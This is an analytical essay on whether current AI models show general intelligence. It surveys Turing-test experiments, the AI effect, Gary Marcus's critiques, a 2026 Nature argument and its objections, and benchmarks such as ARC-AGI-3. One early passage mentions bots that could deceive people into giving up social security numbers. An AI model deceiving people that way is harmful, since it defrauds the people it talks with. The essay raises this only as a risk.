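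Critics could reasonably ask for harder trials, with expert interrogators, cash prizes or conversations lasting hours. But anyone who rejected Eugene only because judges identified it as a machine more often than chance should accept that GPT-4.5 passed.

### Why passing changed so little

The public could already use the models that Jones and Bergen tested, so the result made no new ability available. The ability it measured was also narrow, since passing for a human stranger during a short chat is a small part of most jobs. A company that uses AI to answer customers' questions, for example, needs correct answers and can usually tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

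The test had also moved away from measuring what Turing intended. He imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators were more often right when they picked a witness as the human for *not* knowing something, so a machine had to hide what it knew. ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, partly because some people thought an AI would never be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

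The result's most important practical implication is for deception. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen mentions bots that could persuade people to hand over their social security numbers. Such harm builds up case by case, and nobody would see it begin on the day a model passed.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People now often speak that way, but others still contradict them.

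### The AI effect

People can also refuse to recognise progress that has happened. In her 2004 book *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox": once AI researchers solve a problem, people stop regarding the solution as evidence of intelligence, which leaves the field with only its unsolved problems. This pattern is known as the AI effect, and a saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler summarises it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

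Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but most people now regard them as ordinary software. After Deep Blue's victory, critics said it had won by brute force, searching huge numbers of moves without understanding chess. Similarly, Conversable Economist remarked in 2020 that most so-called AI was better described as machine learning, meaning programs that train themselves on data to make better predictions. That description was accurate, but a program that learns from data can also be intelligent.

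Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience and doing "something really new". He thought that people were generalising from the crude machines they had seen. When one of these predictions fails, a person can drop it and move on to the next without reconsidering the general view behind them.

People are sometimes right to abandon a test after a machine passes it, though. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. Deep Blue could beat grandmasters but couldn't even play checkers, which showed that grandmaster chess didn't require general intelligence and so was a bad test of it.

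### Marcus's lists of failures

Gary Marcus's criticisms of language models are the best-documented modern test of the AI effect. In January 2020 he published simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong and concluded that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches". GPT-3 answered most of them correctly. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then published 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. In early 2025 Marcus reported that ChatGPT made mistakes in tables about American states and Canadian provinces. He had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o. When a user gave similar tasks to o1, a model trained to reason before answering, it made none of the mistakes Marcus had found.

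The published lists of questions that language models got wrong were accurate for the models tested at the time. Later models' success on those questions is imperfect evidence, because the questions and correct answers may have entered the training data. But over several generations, models answered so many of them correctly that the lists were a poor guide to what language models would never do.

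Astral Codex Ten quotes Marcus as replying that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but the "underlying problem" remained. He thought they still lacked an internal model of the world, so anyone who tried could find new failures of the same kinds. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in reasoning about time, causes and physical objects in a day with GPT-4.

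Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find failures. He objected to inferring from those failures that the improvement would stop short of human level, since GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with GPT-3's 63%. One child proves little, but people don't conclude from a child's mistakes that the child has no model of the world.

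Marcus is right that fixing individual examples may not remove a class of error. Testing whether the class remains would require writing new questions of the same kind for each new model and comparing its error rate with people's. "Many failures" is too weak a standard, because a patient examiner could find many in almost anyone. Marcus can also fairly say that o1's gains came from training it to reason and check its work, not just from training it on more text. But o1 was still a language model, and it contained none of the hand-built rules of logic he had recommended.

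In 2023 Marcus and Davis named several kinds of error that can be tracked over time, including miscounting, getting five-digit multiplication wrong, breaking the rules of chess and making things up. The best models have largely stopped making the arithmetic errors, but they still sometimes invent facts.

### When is it fair to change the test?

Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts. Marcus and Davis called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's declaration "an epic act of goal-post shifting", arguing that it lowered the standard for AGI until existing models met it. Sceptics face the charge that they raise the standard whenever a model gets close to meeting it.

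Someone who wants to raise the standard should be able to point to a system that passes the old test but demonstrably lacks the ability it was meant to detect. To lower the standard, they should be able to point to someone or something that has the ability but fails the test. In either case, they should say what result would count as success under the new standard before anyone knows how the next system will score. Someone who can offer neither an example nor a new standard is probably just avoiding conceding the argument.

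By this test, giving up chess as a sign of general intelligence was fair, since Deep Blue clearly passed without having it. Giving up the short Turing test is fair too, because ELIZA tied with GPT-4o, which shows that scores don't follow ability. People who had based their case on the test should still admit that a machine passed it. In *Turing Testing and the Game of Life*, Stevan Harnad (2014) rejected Eugene on the ground that nobody had come close to building a system that can do everything a person with a mind can do, and he can apply the same standard to GPT-4.5.

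The organisers did not need to lower the Turing pass mark to 30% to avoid wrongly failing intelligent players, because two people playing against each other would average 50%. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a better case on arithmetic, because plenty of intelligent adults cannot multiply five-digit numbers in their heads. Their case is weaker on reading and understanding a whole book. An educated adult can do that, and Marcus and Davis also said the models of 2023 could not do it competently.

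Marcus's record is mixed. He offered to find "lots of examples" of failure but didn't say how few would prove him wrong. His later bet with Miles Brundage did specify what AI would have to do for him to lose.

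## Does the behaviour of current models show general intelligence?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment that *Nature* published in February with the subtitle "The evidence is clear", argues that it does. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks all work at the University of California, San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing-test experiment at the same university.) They reach much the same conclusion as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in 2023, but they set out more of their reasoning, so it is easier to see which step each critic rejects.

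### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. We infer it in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
3. Current language models behave in ways that we would accept as strong evidence of general intelligence in a person.
4. General intelligence explains this behaviour better than any rival explanation does.

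If all four hold, we should conclude that current models have general intelligence.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means comparing the explanations that would account for the evidence and provisionally accepting the best one. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tutor who concludes that a student has learned arithmetic because the student does well on arithmetic tests. If the student then does no better than chance on tests from other teachers, cheating or memorised answers become better explanations. In general, a good explanation assumes little, accounts for a lot, makes informative predictions and fits what we already know.

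Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires both breadth, or ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in each. They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

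In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test shows. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman performance, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries of a kind very few people ever make. In February, Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, seven months later, is evidence of the third level in mathematics, but a result in one field can't show the breadth that general intelligence requires.

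They also reject several requirements that people often impose on AI. A generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, because even experts make mistakes in their own fields, or able to do everything, because no individual person can. It doesn't have to resemble a human mind, since an alien could be intelligent while thinking quite differently. Nor does it have to be superintelligent. They seem right to reject these requirements, because demanding perfection, universal ability or superintelligence would disqualify every human being, and demanding a humanlike mind would rule out the alien by definition. But rejecting them isn't by itself evidence that current models are generally intelligent.

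### What the models might lack

Some critics say that language models lack a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are and how they would change. Chen and colleagues reply that any system has a world model if it can predict what would happen under different conditions. By that standard, a language model that can work out what would happen to a full glass on a tilted table has a world model that covers at least glasses and tables.

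Ali Hasan, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, pointed out that this answer conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which Chen and colleagues don't address. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols, and so gives perfect written answers in Chinese without understanding a word. Further testing can't resolve that disagreement, because the thought experiment assumes perfect answers, but it can show whether real models predict reliably. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. The models drew the possum well but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. Another contributor blamed the way companies had added image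 components to language models, and expected the problem to disappear in one to three years.

In the same discussion, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter raised the problem that judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. A model that learns law from those opinions can't find the real reasons in the text, so it reasons like a law student. One reader replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems correct, since a brilliant foreign lawyer who had read only the published opinions would make the same mistake.

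Chen and colleagues have more trouble with embodiment. They argue that requiring a body reflects an anthropocentric bias, because people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that the definition had shifted. The article first defines general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, some of which involve moving a body or handling objects. The radio alien might be intelligent, but it would not have *general* intelligence in that sense. Chen and colleagues chose humans as the standard, so they can't dismiss an ability as irrelevant merely because it is human.

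They could reply that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, or that controlling a hand isn't a cognitive task. The second reply requires them to say what makes a task cognitive, and Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, complains that they never do. If "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence", their definition of intelligence is circular. Whether catching a ball is a cognitive task depends on what the word means, so an experiment can't settle it.

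Experiments could help test a different version of the objection. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, suggested that people care about bodies because general intelligence requires a system to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt. A model that had learned only from text but could plan a repair in an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a plumber would be good evidence against that view. Chen and colleagues give the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but he grew up with a healthy body, so it doesn't show whether intelligence can develop without one.

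On agency, Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports replied that generality itself requires agency, which is a better objection than observing that humans have goals. In an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a generally competent system would have to work out what was worth doing.

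Whether current models can set their own goals is partly testable. Models that reason before answering already set themselves subgoals, abandon dead ends and return to earlier steps. Someone could give a model a broad aim, such as making a clinic run better, and see whether it finds the problems that matter. Another contributor said the lack of further independence is probably a product choice, because companies don't want systems that develop unpredictable goals. Most employees don't choose the broad aim they work towards, and whether general intelligence requires choosing it is a question of definition.

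The fourth objection concerns hallucination, the confident production of false statements. Chen and colleagues say that it is becoming less common and that people also have false memories and biases. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a human error with a similar one made by models. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. The models' error involved an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says that the injured boy is "my son". Models kept giving the expected answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when the user had changed the riddle so that the mother was the parent who died.

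Elisa Freschi, a philosopher, answered on Daily Nous that models make mistakes completely unlike human ones. They often do, but a strange mistake isn't necessarily a more serious one. Another reader argued, more usefully, that a philosophy professor, unlike a model, can usually tell you which questions they are likely to get wrong. Researchers can measure this ability by asking people and models how confident they are in their answers and comparing that with their accuracy. A model that could identify its own guesses would be much easier to rely on, even if it guessed just as often.

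The final objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who reached it in one year. This is true of skills both players already have, but if someone invents a new game and gives each of them an afternoon to learn it, the faster learner will play better. General intelligence surely includes coping with new games, so slow learning matters wherever examples are scarce. The best evidence for Chen and colleagues' view would be models that learn unfamiliar tasks from as few examples as people need, however much data their original training took.

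### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the second premise. He thinks we are right to judge people and machines differently, because we know different things about how they produce their answers.

Maudlin's argument starts from an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation in a look-up table. When someone types a message, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. The computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned the idea in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block worked it out fully in 1981. The machine would pass any typed test of limited length, but Maudlin says that nobody would call it intelligent, and that only the people who wrote the replies were intelligent. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses "psychologism" for the view that two systems could be alike in everything they do or would do, yet differ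 in intelligence because they process information differently.

Maudlin then compares recognising intelligence to identifying an apple in a shop. A quick look is normally enough, but it wouldn't be if many people had been making convincing fakes. Suppose that every real apple and 95% of fakes pass a visual check. If one apple in a thousand is fake, an apple that passes is real with a probability of 99.9%. If half are fake, the probability falls to 51%. The apple looks the same in both cases, but demanding more evidence in the second is reasonable and doesn't show a bias against apples.

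Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers built language models to produce text that resembles the work of a thinking person, so it is circular to treat the resemblance as proof of thought. This is a good reason to discount fluent conversation as evidence. It has less force for tasks with their own standard of success, such as coding, where the program has to run, or mathematics, where the proof has to be valid. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

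So Chen and colleagues can accept Maudlin's point about evidence and still defend their conclusion. In the fruit example, biting the apple would help show whether it is real. If only 1% of fakes pass that test, an apple that passes has a 99% chance of being real, even when half the apples are fake. For AI, the equivalent test is a task that a machine without intelligence would probably fail.

Maudlin does not accept this. When a reader asked whether sufficiently good results alone could persuade him, he said no, because the look-up table could produce them too. But the table is a poor rival explanation for the behaviour of an actual machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) calculates its size for conversations of just 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. The table would need 10,000¹⁰⁰ entries, or 10⁴⁰⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.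 A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits and can hold much longer conversations. Although it may have memorised a great deal, it can't have memorised a reply for every possible conversation.

Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant because his point is conceptual. If an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour in principle, then behaviour can't be what intelligence is. He is right, so intelligence can't be defined purely as good output. Chen and colleagues also call intelligence a "functional property", so to exclude the table they need to say which functions count. But someone inferring the best explanation of a system's behaviour can ignore a rival explanation that could not physically exist. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system need not be larger than the universe to give good answers, but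 this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Choi proposes a measure to distinguish a lookup table from a system that knows something. It divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description in bits. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so it scores log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table with 10,000 entries of the same size scores about 0.0002, so memorising more lowers the score. A short program that multiplies numbers of any length stays the same size while its range of answers grows, so its score rises without limit. Choi calls what the tables do memorising and what the program does knowing.

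This explains why the table seems unintelligent and gives Chen and colleagues a principled reason to exclude it. It also leads Choi to the odd conclusion that a circuit that adds numbers correctly up to a fixed length doesn't know addition, because longer numbers need a larger circuit. And since the measure applies to one domain at a time, a multiplication program can score highly while being useless at everything else, so generality would need separate evidence.

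### Does a known mechanism explain the behaviour?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* published in April, disputes the fourth premise. He says that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as two black boxes comparable by their outputs. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon that nobody fully understands, and we have no explanation besides intelligence for what people can do. Engineers design and build language models, and we know that these work by statistical optimisation for predicting the next token, a word or part of one. Vannacci thinks that this already explains the models' behaviour, so we don't need to attribute it to intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that the known mechanism could not fully account for what a system does.

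The asymmetry is real, but no computer could pass this test, because code, data and hardware account for everything a program does. If neuroscientists explained every human action through the activity of neurons, people would still be intelligent. So a complete explanation of how something works can't by itself rule out intelligence.

Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, had already given the general answer in 2025, which is that a mechanistic explanation replaces a mental one only if the two compete and the mechanistic one explains the behaviour better. Often they don't compete. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a simple logic problem, so a system could learn to reason by learning to predict. Saying "it predicts tokens" is also uninformative, because it fits any output and doesn't help anyone foresee which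 problems a model will solve. The hypothesis that a model can reason about other people's beliefs does yield such predictions, which could turn out to be wrong.

Vannacci's description of the mechanism is also incomplete. A contributor to Leiter Reports explained that companies now train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the models attempt problems and a checker rewards correct answers. This weakens the claim that imitating text alone explains what these models do.

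His argument would work better against a claim about consciousness. Models learn from vast numbers of human descriptions of feelings, which may be enough to explain why they produce such descriptions themselves. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the two explanations plausibly do compete in this case. But Chen and colleagues make a claim about intelligence, and a system might solve problems without feeling anything.

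Feser rejects the method of comparing explanations. In his view, computers can only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. Better performance wouldn't change this, just as a stage magician's tricks don't become real magic by getting better. If he is right, no further behaviour could be evidence that AI is intelligent. A reader of his blog asked whether the theory implies there is anything computers will never be able to do. Unless it does, it can't help anyone forecast which jobs AI will take over or which discoveries it will make.

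### Statistical approximation and flexible competence

Evidence can test the third premise most directly. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (the longer version of their reply in *Nature*), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake test scores for general intelligence. In their view, models produce ever better statistical approximations of what intelligent people write, while general intelligence means flexible competence that remains reliable in new situations.

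They support this with several examples. In one set of medical studies, models stayed accurate even when they were missing key information, but became unstable after minor changes to the data. A doctor who diagnosed a patient correctly without the necessary facts would worry us, because the diagnosis must have come from something other than those facts. In another study, people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. People and models often agreed on the final rating, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less confident or withheld judgement, while models tended to answer confidently even when the input flagged the uncertainty.

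These findings show that matching answers can hide important differences, but they don't show that "statistical approximation" and intelligence are mutually exclusive. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite pigeons that learned to sort photographs by whether they contained people, and could then sort photographs they had never seen. They say that this doesn't imply abstract reasoning. That's a fair conclusion, but we can draw it because a pigeon can do so little else with the idea of a person. It can't describe one or guess what one wants. If a system approximated human answers well enough across unfamiliar problems of every kind, it would have the flexible competence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues say is missing.

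They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, and cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as the older standard. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But this definition is also based on behaviour, so it supports the demand for harder and more varied tests but gives no reason to look for a special mechanism behind the results.

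Part of their evidence is already out of date. They dismissed AI's early successes on open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems had gone unsolved due to obscurity. That objection doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes proof, since the problem was among the most famous in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, also weaken the claim that models can't cope with novelty. Astra's score jumped when it was run with a harness that preserved its reasoning, but this result is harder to interpret. The standard harness may have hidden an ability that Astra already had, or Astra may still depend on people to build the right support around it.

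Current models are still unreliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, describes their human-like behaviour as often brittle, with small changes causing mistakes. It also describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which what a model says doesn't match what it does as an agent. Researchers could measure progress by changing the wording and irrelevant details of a task and comparing how much performance drops in models and in people. If the drop became about the same for both across many kinds of work, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would lose their best argument.

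### Is there one thing to measure?

The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects mainly to the question itself. In the blog post *Turing cycles*, he calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. He also objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence or science-fiction robots even when an author explicitly rules these out.

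This challenges the first premise, that people clearly have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention the view that nobody has it, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Magnus's view is less extreme, because he can accept that people are intelligent while denying that their many abilities amount to a single level that a machine could reach.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Any single score would require someone to decide how much each goal and environment should count, and equally reasonable choices would rank the same systems differently. They argue that AI is likely to be "strange", combining superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make. Neither an absurd mistake nor an excellent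 IQ test result is therefore enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues can reply that a concept without precise boundaries still has clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap, but a truckload of sand is one. This reply works only if models have nearly all the abilities that make up general intelligence, with nothing important missing. The ten-domain scale of Hendrycks and colleagues is one attempt to list those abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% on it in 2025, a much less favourable picture than "the evidence is clear" suggests.

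People who disagree about whether to call a model generally intelligent can still agree on a list of abilities to test, such as whether it learns a new game from a few examples, knows when it is guessing, or chooses sensible priorities for a clinic. If a model could do all of these but could not catch a ball, Chen and Story would agree on the facts and disagree only about the label.

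## Which capability tests have been passed, and what does passing prove?

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AGI Society compared the model's published results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing's. Astra had done extremely well on some of them and moderately well on others, and nobody had tried it on many of the rest.

Astra's two near-perfect scores were 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It did less well at practical work on computers, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a desktop, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it types commands, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 57.2% with tools. Astra got many tasks wrong, but these benchmarks have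 no agreed pass mark for AGI, so it would be misleading to say that it failed them.

Astra has no recorded results on most of the older proposed tests. The AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Steve Wozniak's coffee test needs a robot, because the machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Astra was only a week old, so it could hardly have done that. Astra might pass some of these tests, but they aren't evidence for or against it until someone runs them.

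### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every one. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished. A model's score depends on how its number of moves compares with that baseline, so a model that stumbles on the answer after hundreds of attempts gets little credit.

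Until recently, models did very poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In the better of its two harnesses, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected that even a model able to solve the games would need far more moves than a person.

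Those harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and preserves only the notes the model writes. Astra's notes were in a dense, roughly algebraic shorthand that recorded where objects were and which moves to make next. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, so Astra can continue its earlier thinking instead of reconstructing it from notes. It also compacts long conversations so that they still fit in the context window.

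ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The 96.7% came with reasoning effort set to "none", so Astra did better in the adapter without deliberate reasoning than in the standard harness with the maximum amount. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from lost context rather than weak reasoning. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

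An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that preserved reasoning and compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. Astra's lower score of 62.7% comes from a different, semi-private set, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even this score was not bad by human standards.

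### Which score belongs to "the system"?

The two scores are for different systems, Astra with a minimal interface and Astra with OpenAI's memory features. Which score matters depends on what someone wants to claim.

The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including some by its publisher, The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

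The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. A human player remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. A person who forgot everything except their written notes after each move would presumably score worse, and nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Deciding what to write down is part of coping with an unfamiliar situation, so it is reasonable to test, but it is an extra requirement that the human testers did not have to meet.

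Engineers can also build hints about how the games work into a harness, in which case they deserve some of the credit for the results. The adapter has no such hints. It contains nothing about ARC-AGI-3 and uses documented features that any developer can switch on for any task. In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and patrol predictors for particular games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, even though Astra wrote the tools itself.

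The ARC-AGI-3 games are a limited sample of intelligence, however they are scored. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move always has the same effect. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out many other aspects of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general".

Scores on the other benchmarks deserve some caution too. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back again, and a rival model's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%. One evaluation specialist said such changes are routine in the last hours before a launch, because the model version, the harness and the grading are still changing. Two Stanford researchers were more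 critical and called rerunning tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". On either account, a gap of a few points between two models means very little.

On the Intelligence Index, a battery of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced.

### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

A single benchmark can't settle whether a system is general, so researchers have built frameworks that combine tests of many abilities. In March 2026, half a year before Astra, Jensen Huang had already said that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that recent research papers contradicted his claim and proposed new ways to measure AGI.

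Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, is a grid. One side separates narrow systems, which handle a particular task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The other side gives the level of performance:

- **Level 0, No AI:** ordinary software, such as a calculator program.
- **Level 1, Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
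- **Level 2, Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Level 3, Expert:** at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Level 4, Virtuoso:** at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- **Level 5, Superhuman:** better than every person.

"Skilled" means people who have the skill in question, so a system that translates French is compared with people who know French. DeepMind's researchers placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at level 1 for general systems, and thought no system had reached level 2, "Competent AGI". They rate autonomy separately, on a scale from a tool under full human control to an independent agent, so a very capable system can be used as a tool without losing its level.

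These levels are a better vocabulary than "AGI or not", and they clarify the argument about Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay. The two were right that the models of 2023 were general if level 1 is enough, but their critics were asking for level 2 or 3.

Rating Astra is harder, because the framework defines its levels as percentiles of people, while most benchmarks report only the share of tasks a model got right. A score of 72.6% on OSWorld could be far above or far below the median office worker. ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline, and Astra with the adapter beat the median person on nearly every game level, which is evidence of at least competent performance at learning abstract games. Calling Astra a Competent AGI would require similar comparisons for most other kinds of mental work, and the framework has no fixed list of them.

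### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
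| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, inferring what others think | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
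| Vision | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability breaks down into smaller ones, with tasks that anyone can try. To test long-term memory, for example, a user might ask the model for the ending of a novel draft they showed it yesterday. The tasks are deliberately ordinary, and many are easy for people.

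The project has published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra has no official percentage. But based on the table, Astra's most famous results would add little to GPT-5's score. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was missing three points. Even if Astra's performance earned all three, the total would rise only from 57% to 60%. Its near-perfect FrontierMath score would add nothing, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. Astra may well have gained points elsewhere, for instance in vision, but these results don't show that.

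A plain average can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%, although it couldn't remember anything it learned after training. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a correction using generalised means. For ten scores *x* between 0 and 1, the generalised mean is

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lowering *p* gives weak areas more influence. GPT-5 scores 57% with *p* = 1 and 49% with *p* = 0.5. As *p* approaches 0, its score falls to zero because it scores zero on one of the abilities. The proposal combines the results over a range of values of *p*, which gives GPT-5 about 24%.

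The right figure depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Often it can. A forgetful person with a good diary can do many jobs well, and a model that reads its old notes may too. But the diary wouldn't do much to help them learn the violin. A score of 24% is also a rather odd description of a system that had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so publishing the ten separate scores is probably more useful than arguing about how to combine them.

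A deeper worry is that a list taken from human psychology may not suit AI. Human minds are built alike, so a tester can infer a good deal about a person from tests of a few abilities. In AI, those abilities may be related differently. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose language and still play chess or do mathematics, while language models have no clear separation between language and reasoning. A model might therefore pass the sample tasks for an ability but fail at things that any person who passed them could do.

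### The Marcus and Brundage bet

The fairest tests are those that both sides accepted before the result was known. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage set the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listing ten tasks with a passing mark of eight. They grouped the tasks by the kind of person who can do them.

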